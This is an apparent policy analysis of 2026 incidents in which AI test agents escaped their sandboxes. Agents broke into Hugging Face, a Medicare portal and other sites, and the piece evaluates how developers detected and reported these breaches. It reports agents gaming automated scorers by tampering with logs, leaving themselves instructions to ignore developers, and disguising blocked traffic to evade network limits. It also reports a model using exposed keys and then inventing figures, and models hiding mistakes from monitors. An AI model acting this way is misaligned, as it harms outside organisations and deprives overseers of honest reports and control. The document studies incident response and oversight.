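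On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared server crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

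OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the compromise. Software companies have an established way of reporting flaws to one another, and OpenAI's staff evidently knew whom to contact. They seem to have had no similar routine for passing on signs that agents were leaving their test network.

Acting on these signs might have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring, so the system might perform less well against an unfamiliar kind of escape. The company is also working on a system to end a test automatically if staff do not respond to an alert. That would not have helped on 27 June, when staff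 responded but let the test continue.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

| Date (UTC where a time is given) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, with the attacker still unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
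| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company again |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses that its agents were responsible |

On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and said it had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The companies had been in touch three days earlier. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name by then, they might have made the connection sooner by comparing technical details.

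Most of the delay came before detection. The alert on 19 July came 199 hours after the first leak, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face by the end of the following day.

199 hours to detect + at most 36 hours to verify and notify = at most 235 hours

Detection therefore took at least 84 per cent of the time. A 24-hour deadline counted from the alert would have expired at 12:03 on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face published its account. The notice still had some value because it identified the attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement now that it knew who was responsible.

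While OpenAI's staff investigated, agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This happened in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test.

The agents also entered other systems. From 9 July, they controlled software that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and they used someone's account on another, unnamed service to store files. Reuters reported the compromise of the Modal customer on 28 July, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement the same day to say that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to continue notifying the owners of the services directly, but the account holder, not the service's owner, has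 to change a leaked password.

OpenAI also had to correct its first statement, made on 21 July, which described the second model as "pre-release". A week later, it called the model a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also said in the first statement that the agents broke in to get the test answers. The outside investigators later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

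Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as the company dates its corrections. That is a fair standard for a fast first notice, but OpenAI could have left out the motive, because Hugging Face did not need it to secure its systems.

### The outside investigation

The main independent evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 agent transcripts. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents tampered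 with their logs to deceive the automated scorer. Such tampering could also mislead a developer that relies on the logs to detect an intrusion, so the developer needs network records that agents cannot alter as well.

OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed signs from May and June and all the contacts with Hugging Face. The public can check part of the timeline against Hugging Face's disclosure, but OpenAI is the only source for when its staff first suspected their own agents.

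### Which authorities knew

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, identifies the agency as the FBI.

It is less clear whom OpenAI told in the United States. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, without naming them, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed it. The section of OpenAI's technical report on its initial response describes the company's work with Hugging Face and JFrog but names no authority.

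The European record is somewhat better. On 23 July, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials quoted by Foo (2026) said OpenAI did so before the incident became public. If so, it notified the Commission by 21 July, within about a day of linking its agents to the attack.

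American officials had to ask OpenAI for information after the breach. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had urged Congress to ask which company identified the breach first and when OpenAI notified Hugging Face. OpenAI answered both questions in its August report, but no American incident-reporting law had clearly required it to do so.

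### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems. Anthropic counted six affected runs, four of them against the same organisation, and the earliest incident took place in April (Willison, 2026).

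CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests and informed the affected organisations in the week of its public disclosure on 30 July. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three when it published its account. The other two had not detected the intrusions, so Anthropic's message gave them their first chance to repair their systems and check whether anyone else had got in the same way. Hugging Face, by contrast, had contained its attacker before OpenAI contacted it.

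Some of the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts from the start. According to CyberScoop, the model Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking live systems and continued. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but concluded it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it judged that its target was real. Anthropic could in principle have searched the transcripts for such passages soon after each run, but reading every transcript by hand would have been impractical, since only about one run in 23,500 led to an intrusion.

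If developers had to report every successful intrusion into an outside system, Anthropic would have filed three reports from its 141,006 runs, few enough for even a small state office to handle.

### Meta, Google and the UK institute

Much less is public about Meta and Google. Axios reported that Meta, like Anthropic, had acknowledged that its models hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. Google's case arose from a test in May, and the company confirmed it in September, at least three months later. The affected organisation may have heard much earlier than the public.

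The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own account of late-July test runs in early August, about a week and a half later. This suggests that a tester can publish quickly if it notices the problem soon after the run. However, a public body risks less by disclosing an incident than a company that faces lawsuits and competitors does.

| Case | Intrusion or test | Discovery by the developer or tester | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
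|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; connection made on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Modal customer | From 9 July | Unknown | Unknown | 28 July |
| OpenAI: account on an unnamed service | 9–13 July | By 20 July | Unknown | 28 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Earliest in April | Between 21 and 30 July | Two in the week of 27 July; third still pending on 30 July | 30 July |
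| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | Early August |

### When a contractor runs the test

Anthropic's three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers. Irregular was also involved in the Meta and Google cases. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner for leaving the environment connected to the internet.

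The European Code and the three American state laws place the duty to report on the model's developer, so a testing firm that trains no frontier model has no duty under them. This rule at least makes clear who must notify the authorities. The developer also usually has the transcripts, and Anthropic itself found the intrusions and told the contractor.

It is less clear when the deadline starts if the contractor finds out first. Suppose Irregular's staff noticed on a Monday that an agent had broken into a real company's systems, but didn't tell the developer until the following Monday. A 72-hour deadline counted from the developer's own discovery would fall on Thursday of the second week, ten days after the contractor knew. If the contractor's knowledge counted as the developer's, the report would have been due a week earlier.

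Lawmakers should choose the second reading, even though penalising a developer for its contractor's silence may seem harsh. The developer chooses the contractor and can require it by contract to telephone within an hour, whereas the victim has no such influence over either company. Without this rule, a developer would also gain time by hiring a contractor that was slow to pass on bad news.

The contract should also specify who calls the victim. A contractor may hold the network records that identify the organisation, while the developer knows from the transcripts what the agent did there. If neither has clear responsibility, each may assume the other has called. The safest arrangement is for the company that identifies the victim first to call immediately and then tell the other. A second call from the other company would do little harm.

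If a contractor serves several developers and one of them discovers that a test network is open to the internet, the contractor should also check every other client's tests and warn those affected. Confidentiality terms may prevent it from naming the first client, but it can still describe the faulty setting. Once Anthropic told Irregular what had happened, Irregular was better placed than anyone else to look for the same fault in other developers' tests.

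### How much a deadline could have helped

Anthropic's earliest intrusion took place no later than 30 April, at least 82 days before OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. Anthropic then found the incidents and informed two of the organisations within nine days. A 24-hour deadline counted from discovery could have brought those notices forward by at most eight days. It could not have led to a notice in May or June, because nobody at Anthropic knew of an intrusion then.

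The Google case does not support the same conclusion, although its public disclosure came months after the test. A deadline counted from discovery could have produced an early notice if Google's staff discovered the incident in May, but it would have made almost no difference if they discovered it in September. The discovery date in Meta's case is also unknown, as is the date of the intrusion.

A duty to search test records at regular intervals would speed up detection more than a shorter notification deadline would. Anthropic completed most or all of its review in nine days. If it had done a similar review at the end of each month, it could have found the April intrusion by about 9 May. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because by July Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure what kind of behaviour to look for. A simpler check for connections to outside addresses could still have caught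 the basic fault.

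## OpenAI's own reporting procedures

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI knew about the episode, which it now calls the "wiki incident", but did not disclose it. Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective made it public on 4 September. Twelve days later, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour to the public.

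The agents were working on timed tasks that required online research. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they used the wiki to pass answers and links between groups of agents. Some tried to reconstruct the random numbers behind the questions to predict the next ones. Others shared ways around the limits of their test environment, such as making a blocked request look like traffic to a legitimate Microsoft address. They posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and left about 1,000 more posts on other public sites.

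The first post went up on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, and the agents posted backups. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's own network in San Francisco browsed the wiki the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. If that visitor was an employee who had found the posts, OpenAI had the facts 28 days after the first post and 75 days before the researchers published. The visit does not show what the company's leaders knew, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that they learned of the incident some weeks before it became public and kept it quiet while dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in.

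### Research finding or security incident

OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's instructions or safety limits, mainly as a research question. It published such findings in papers and in the system cards that accompany new models. The Hugging Face break-in harmed the security of two companies, so it went through the ordinary procedure for security incidents. OpenAI said the wiki posts were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

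This distinction has some merit, because an open wiki accepts posts from strangers and an agent needs no stolen password to write on one. But some of the posts explained how to get past network controls, and a security team would want to read them whatever the behaviour is called. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when the leaders handling a compromised server didn't know that agents had been using it as a message board. When a company sends reports of misalignment to its researchers and reports of intrusions to its security staff, a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. OpenAI now accepts that misalignment has begun to have effects outside its laboratories.

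The European Code of Practice also fits this kind of case poorly, since only two of its four triggers come close to covering it. The five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, and it is hard to say whose security the agents breached by writing on a public page. OpenAI could count the agents' bypassing of its own network limits as a breach, but the Code does not clearly require it to. The 15-day deadline covers serious harm to property, among other things. Thousands of unwanted posts took up the moderator's time, but few people would call that serious harm on a site that hardly anyone used.

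The Next Web rejects OpenAI's claim that no clear standard for reporting misalignment exists, because OpenAI signed the Code. But it agrees that the Code does not cover misalignment that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm. OpenAI did file a report about the wiki with the European Commission, so a company can report an incident even if it fits the Code's categories poorly.

### From an employee's flag to a public report

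OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. Any employee can start the process by flagging an example for possible publication. According to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*, technical staff from the safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened and what remains uncertain. They decide whether to publish and which facts they can share. They also assess whether the incident affected a third party who needs private notice before publication.

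The reviewers assign each case to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* (Gulf News) give the same time limits.

| Track | Type of case | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | Within 12 business days |
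| Larger investigation | Complex cases, especially those involving third parties | No fixed date; an initial notice as soon as possible |

If an employee flags a case on Monday 19 October 2026 and the days are counted from the flag, a case on the fastest track would become public by Tuesday 27 October, eight calendar days later. A minor investigation would run until Wednesday 4 November, 16 calendar days after the flag. Neither Fried and Sabin nor Gulf News specifies when the count starts. If it started only when reviewers chose a track, and they took ten business days to choose, a report on the fastest track could appear as late as 10 November and still be on time. Counting from the flag would be safer because it gives reviewers no reason to leave a difficult case unclassified.

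Fried and Sabin report that employees who want to disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. This would help if a reviewer underestimated a case, but it would have helped less in the wiki incident if, as Reuters reported, the leaders themselves had kept the matter quiet. OpenAI tells reviewers to favour transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain, which should help with cases that fit no familiar category.

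The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI alone decides what to publish under it. Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulations. The company wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It is also preparing proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

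### The first six reports

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. One concerned an unreleased model that left instructions for itself to ignore the developer's messages. It wrote them into the summaries an agent uses to continue a long task, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing them. In another case, agents told to use only local files put a workbook on a public hosting site so that other agents could fetch it.

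The oldest case dates from October 2025. A model could not find a source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite it. OpenAI published its report at least 320 days later, counting from October 31. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. A fixed deadline for each case removes that reason for waiting.

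In the hardest of the six cases to classify, a model was asked for a company's earnings figures. It searched public code for exposed access keys and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented them. An alignment researcher might focus on the invented figures, and the case could then be fast-tracked as an example of dishonesty. But the owner of a key mainly needs to know that it is exposed and that someone has used it. The owner can cancel the key within minutes of a private message, so the reviewers' question about third parties matters more here than the publication date.

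Readers cannot use the six reports to judge how common such behaviour is. OpenAI called them an initial set that did not show the full range or severity of the cases covered, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. A yearly count of flagged cases, including how many were on each track and how many reviewers decided not to publish, would give outsiders a better idea without revealing more about any single incident.

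The process also depends on an employee noticing something to flag. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. It also believes it should train such models without live internet access, and has disconnected the computers it uses for this from the internet. These changes should prevent some escapes and help staff notice others sooner. However, monitoring works best when a model writes out its intention to cheat. Another of the six reports described models in training that tried to conceal their mistakes, and monitors may miss similar behaviour if the models leave it out of their written reasoning.

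### Why complex cases have no fixed date

The third track covers the cases most likely to have harmed somebody outside OpenAI, yet it has the loosest deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have belonged on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that break-in a day after linking its agents to it, though the framework would have allowed the company to wait much longer.

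One reason for the flexibility is that publication can expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Suppose an agent gets into the payroll company through an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program that 5,000 other companies also use. A detailed report eight days later could show attackers how to break into all of them. The program's maker may need weeks to write a fix and get customers to install it. OpenAI gives the discovery of an unknown vulnerability in widely used software as an example of when it might delay even the initial notice.

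Complex cases also take longer to understand. OpenAI had to correct its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, and errors in an early report could damage another company's reputation. OpenAI intends to give advance notice to any third party that a report would identify, even when the agents crossed no security boundary. This would include the operator of a wiki, who might otherwise first read about the incident in the press.

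These are good reasons for a flexible publication date, but not for delaying a private warning. Even if the agents had entered hundreds of companies' systems, OpenAI could tell those companies to disconnect the program and change their passwords without explaining how the attack worked.

The framework requires reviewers to consider notifying affected parties privately before publication, but sets no separate deadline for doing so. On the first two tracks, OpenAI must contact them before the publication deadline, which is the sixth or twelfth business day. The third track involves the organisations with the most at stake, but it has no publication deadline and therefore no deadline for contacting them.

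OpenAI could fix this without publishing anything sooner. It could promise to contact an affected party within 24 hours of identifying it, whichever track the case is on. It could also borrow from the European Code and publish a short update every four weeks while a complex case remains open. Attackers would learn very little from a statement that the investigation is continuing and that details are being withheld for security reasons.

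Legal deadlines still apply to complex cases. According to Outlook India, OpenAI puts its security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations ahead of the framework when an incident affects a third party. If the payroll break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI would have to send the AI Office a first report within five days, sooner than even the fastest public report, whichever track it chose.

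### Telling the maker of faulty software

OpenAI already had a more detailed procedure for one kind of outsider. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers security flaws that the company finds in other people's software, including flaws found by AI agents. A finding goes through these steps:

1. Staff check that the flaw is real and prepare an account of its effects, the affected versions and, where possible, a way to reproduce it.
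2. A security engineer who did not find the flaw reviews the report.
3. OpenAI sends it privately to the software's maker, preferably to a dedicated security address or through a private report on the code-sharing site GitHub.
4. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing.

The policy has no strict publication timeline. OpenAI may publish a flaw without the maker's consent if attackers are already exploiting it, if OpenAI cannot reach the maker, or if the maker has not acted with appropriate diligence. It may also report the flaw to national computer emergency teams or to CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Without these exceptions, an unresponsive maker could keep a dangerous flaw secret indefinitely.

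In the payroll example, the maker of the file-transfer program would receive a careful report under this policy. The payroll company only uses the program, so it would not ordinarily receive one, although the policy allows wider warnings. The maker can fix the flaw for everyone, but only the payroll company can cancel the passwords that the agent copied.

### Notices to dozens of organisations

On 25 September, nine days after publishing the framework, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity during training and testing. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company was reviewing its models' past activity on the internet and sending notices on a rolling basis. Rolling notices are better than waiting for a complete list, because organisations identified early can make repairs while the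 review continues.

OpenAI sends a notice if a model may have bypassed security controls or made an online service less available, or if misaligned behaviour had some other negative effect on a site. This test is wider than the Code's and includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam", meaning posts that may change the information on a site and require someone to clean it up. OpenAI's example is the use of wiki pages as message boards. The moderator in Germany qualified for a notice under this test, even though the incident did not count as a security breach.

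OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies where this is needed to protect them, and leaves each free to disclose the notice. A company with an unrepaired server has good reason to want that protection. But outsiders cannot tell whether notices took a day or several months unless they know when each intrusion happened, when OpenAI discovered it and when it sent the notice. OpenAI could publish those three dates for every case without naming the organisations.

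Some of the websites belong to governments, universities and public agencies. OpenAI says this is partly because research tasks often direct its models to authoritative sources. A developer can use that pattern when preparing a contact list. It can't foresee a break-in at an obscure payroll company, but it can see from its logs which outside sites its agents visit most. Staff could look up and test security contacts for the few hundred most-visited sites before an incident.

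### Critical safety incidents and the response plan

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers reports to authorities. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's SB 53, and it also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the European Code requires. Because California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, the promises in this document carry more legal weight than those in the misalignment framework.

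The section on critical safety incidents summarises OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator, the press or activity outside OpenAI's services. The plan sets out how to decide whether the event qualifies, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams then contain the damage and investigate the cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also analyses whether the law requires a report and whether it should contact anyone else outside the company, including under its voluntary commitments. If an incident is reportable, OpenAI will inform "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines".

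OpenAI thus promises to obey the law but names no agency and sets no deadline in hours. The published section also has no severity levels for incidents. The framework's three "risk tiers" for dangers such as cyberattacks grade a model's capabilities, so a model in the lowest tier could still cause a serious incident, such as deleting a hospital's files. The section doesn't say which role is responsible for sending a notice, and notice to affected parties would fall under the general phrase about other outside contact.

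According to the document, OpenAI will gather information for its report from "the investigation and remediation phase", so a hurried employee might also conclude that reporting comes after remediation. Waiting until then could still meet California's ordinary 15-day limit, but not its 24-hour limit for an imminent danger to life.

| Procedure | Recipients named in public | Published deadline |
|---|---|---|
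| Misalignment framework | The public; affected third parties where staff consider private notice necessary | Six or 12 business days for publication, or no fixed date; private notice has no deadline of its own |
| Frontier Governance Framework and its response plan | "Appropriate authorities" | Whatever the applicable law requires |
| Outbound coordinated disclosure policy | The software's maker; possibly emergency teams, CISA or the public | None |

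OpenAI also has a plan for cybersecurity incidents, so the payroll break-in could fall under four procedures. It would be an intrusion, a possible AI safety incident, an example of misalignment and perhaps the discovery of a software flaw. One incident lead should therefore be responsible for calling the payroll company, whichever team receives the case first.

OpenAI could publish more of the plan without helping attackers. The useful parts would be the events that belong in each severity level, the job title of the person who must send the notice, and the number of hours allowed for reaching an affected party. The company evidently has some of the staff for this, since its answer to a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. Outsiders cannot compare those arrangements with what happens in an incident unless they know the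 thresholds.

The scope of the governance framework is also uncertain. Its risk procedures apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI never externally deployed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The response plan is broad and may well cover such a model, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that it applies to any model able to act outside the company's systems.

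### What other developers had promised by 2025

The Future of Life Institute's survey also covered whether companies had promised to notify governments. The table shows the companies' policies in 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, so their later policies may differ.

| Developer | Commitment in 2025 | Event that triggers notice | Deadline in the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Notify a relevant US government entity | A model needs stronger protection than the company's ASL-2 safety standard | None |
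| Google DeepMind | Aim to share relevant information with appropriate authorities where this would help the safety of frontier AI | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to overall public safety | None |
| Meta | The institute found none | – | – |
| xAI | The institute found none | – | – |

ASL-2 was a level on Anthropic's scale of safeguards, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability level" for the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Both commitments therefore depend on what a model can do and apply even without an incident. They could warn a government about a dangerous model before anyone has misused it, which a duty to report incidents cannot do.

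But a model can break into a company without reaching a new capability level. Anthropic's intrusions came to light through a search of old test runs, and a commitment to report the need for stronger safeguards would not by itself have led to a notice about them. Google DeepMind's promise is narrower because it is only an aim, and it gives the company nothing to share if the company believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk. Neither commitment provides for notifying the organisation whose systems an agent has entered.

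These gaps matter less for regulators now than they did in 2025, because the European and Californian rules impose their own incident duties. Victims may still have only a developer's promise to notify them. OpenAI's framework is an improvement for them because it at least requires reviewers to consider whether someone outside the company needs to know.

The Chinese developer Z.ai reported the most specific preparations in the institute's survey. Besides its 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies, it reported an emergency plan with a set activation threshold, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster. It also said it had held at least one live emergency drill in the previous year. These answers are self-reported, and a drill does not prove that a real notice would arrive on time. Still, they describe who would act, when and through which contacts, and another developer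 could publish the same details without revealing anything about its models.

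## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's response

Early on 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days later to a mailbox for tips from the public. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after that.

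On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to set out the sequence of events. The documents show in unusual detail what happened to a developer's notice after it arrived.

### From the portal to the Prime Minister's office

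The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. At around 4 or 5 am it turned to the Medicare portal, where researchers look up aggregate figures. The site rejected some of its requests, but the agent got the server to carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

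An OpenAI spokesperson said the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers called the impact minor.

| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal |
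| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| Early September | The Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 14 September | They begin to check whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it |
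| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Public accounts of the other activity by OpenAI's agents have changed since the announcement. On 24 September ministers named three other government sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and Marles said the visits appeared "entirely normal". The tabled documents show that the agent had tried to reach non-public data at the institute. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

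### How the 92 days divide

The time from the break-in to the news reaching the Prime Minister's office splits into the same four parts as in the payroll example:

54 days to detect + 29 to verify and decide + 1.5 to deliver + 7.5 to pass on = 92 days

The first two figures depend on the record of 12 August. If OpenAI's staff found the breach earlier in August, detection took less time and verification took more. Either way, 83 of the 92 days, or 90 per cent, passed before OpenAI sent anything.

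Each part needs a different remedy. The savings in the table are estimates.

| Part of the delay | Days | Remedy | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 54 | The developer searches its test records at the end of every month | 34 days, if the search took nine days |
| Verification and decision | 29 | A 72-hour deadline, counted from the developer's first record of the incident | 26 days |
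| Delivery | 1.5 | A tested contact list with a staffed telephone line | Almost all of it |
| Passing the news on | 7.5 | A rule that agencies tell the central authorities within 24 hours of reading a credible notice | 6.5 days |

With all four remedies in place, the Prime Minister's office could have heard on about 13 July instead of 19 September.

The estimate for monitoring is the least certain. Anthropic's search took about nine days, but OpenAI's covered billions of runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors to examine some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A month at that rate would cost over $15 million. But part of that money is spent on old records, and a search for one revealing pattern would need far less computing. Albanese said the portal had clearly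 been telling the agent "no", so a developer could look first for agents that get into a site after repeated refusals.

Services Australia could also have looked for the same pattern. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

Having a deadline would have mattered more than its exact length. Counted from 12 August, a 24-hour limit would have expired on 13 August, a 72-hour limit on 15 August and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. Even the longest would have brought the notice forward by two weeks. But if the deadline had started only on confirmation, OpenAI could have argued that it was still validating the facts in September, and the deadline might not have brought the notice forward at all.

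A contact list would have got the notice delivered only a day and a half sooner, but it could also have avoided most of the delay inside the government. If OpenAI had phoned the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that helps other departments with cybersecurity, at the same time as Services Australia, officials at the centre of government could have known on 10 September.

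### A notice written as a vulnerability report

OpenAI's security team described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The team wrote in its email that a model had used the public reporting page to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model took personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

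A technician could start work from this information. However, the passages that Information Age quotes do not include the date of the break-in or the date OpenAI discovered it. Staff need the date of the break-in to know which logs to search. The discovery date would have shown them that the sender had already had the facts for a month, which might have persuaded somebody to treat the email as urgent.

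The label probably affected how staff handled the message too. When an outside researcher reports a flaw, the recipient first checks whether the flaw exists, whereas the first job after an intrusion is to preserve the logs and find out what the intruder did. OpenAI was reporting an intrusion, but it worded its message like a flaw report and sent it to the mailbox for those reports, and Services Australia's staff spent their first days validating the vulnerability. They would have been less likely to leave the message until Monday if the subject line had said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government server without permission.

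OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 am in Canberra, which was 9:42 on Wednesday morning in San Francisco. An email is a poor way to reach someone at that hour. Services Australia's Cyber Security Operation Centre works around the clock, so OpenAI could have reached its duty staff immediately by telephone if it had obtained the number beforehand.

Albanese objected to the channel as well as the delay. He called the manner of the notification "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that *The Guardian* later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. Using AI to help write to a government looks careless, but it would have done no harm if the facts were right and the email had reached the right people.

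### What ministers and parliament heard

Marles met Altman about a week before OpenAI sent the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which HeadTopics staff and an AI tool compiled from press reports. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach about three weeks before that meeting. The article does not report whether Altman knew of the breach.

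If Altman knew, he could have told the Deputy Prime Minister in person but did not. If he did not know, OpenAI's security staff had failed to tell him that one of the company's agents had broken into the systems of a government he was about to meet. OpenAI could address the second possibility with a simple internal rule requiring the security team to list every open incident involving a country before any executive meets its government.

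OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected parties. It had since learned, he said, that it was "better to inform even with partial information", and to use several channels so that different parts of a government would know. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia.

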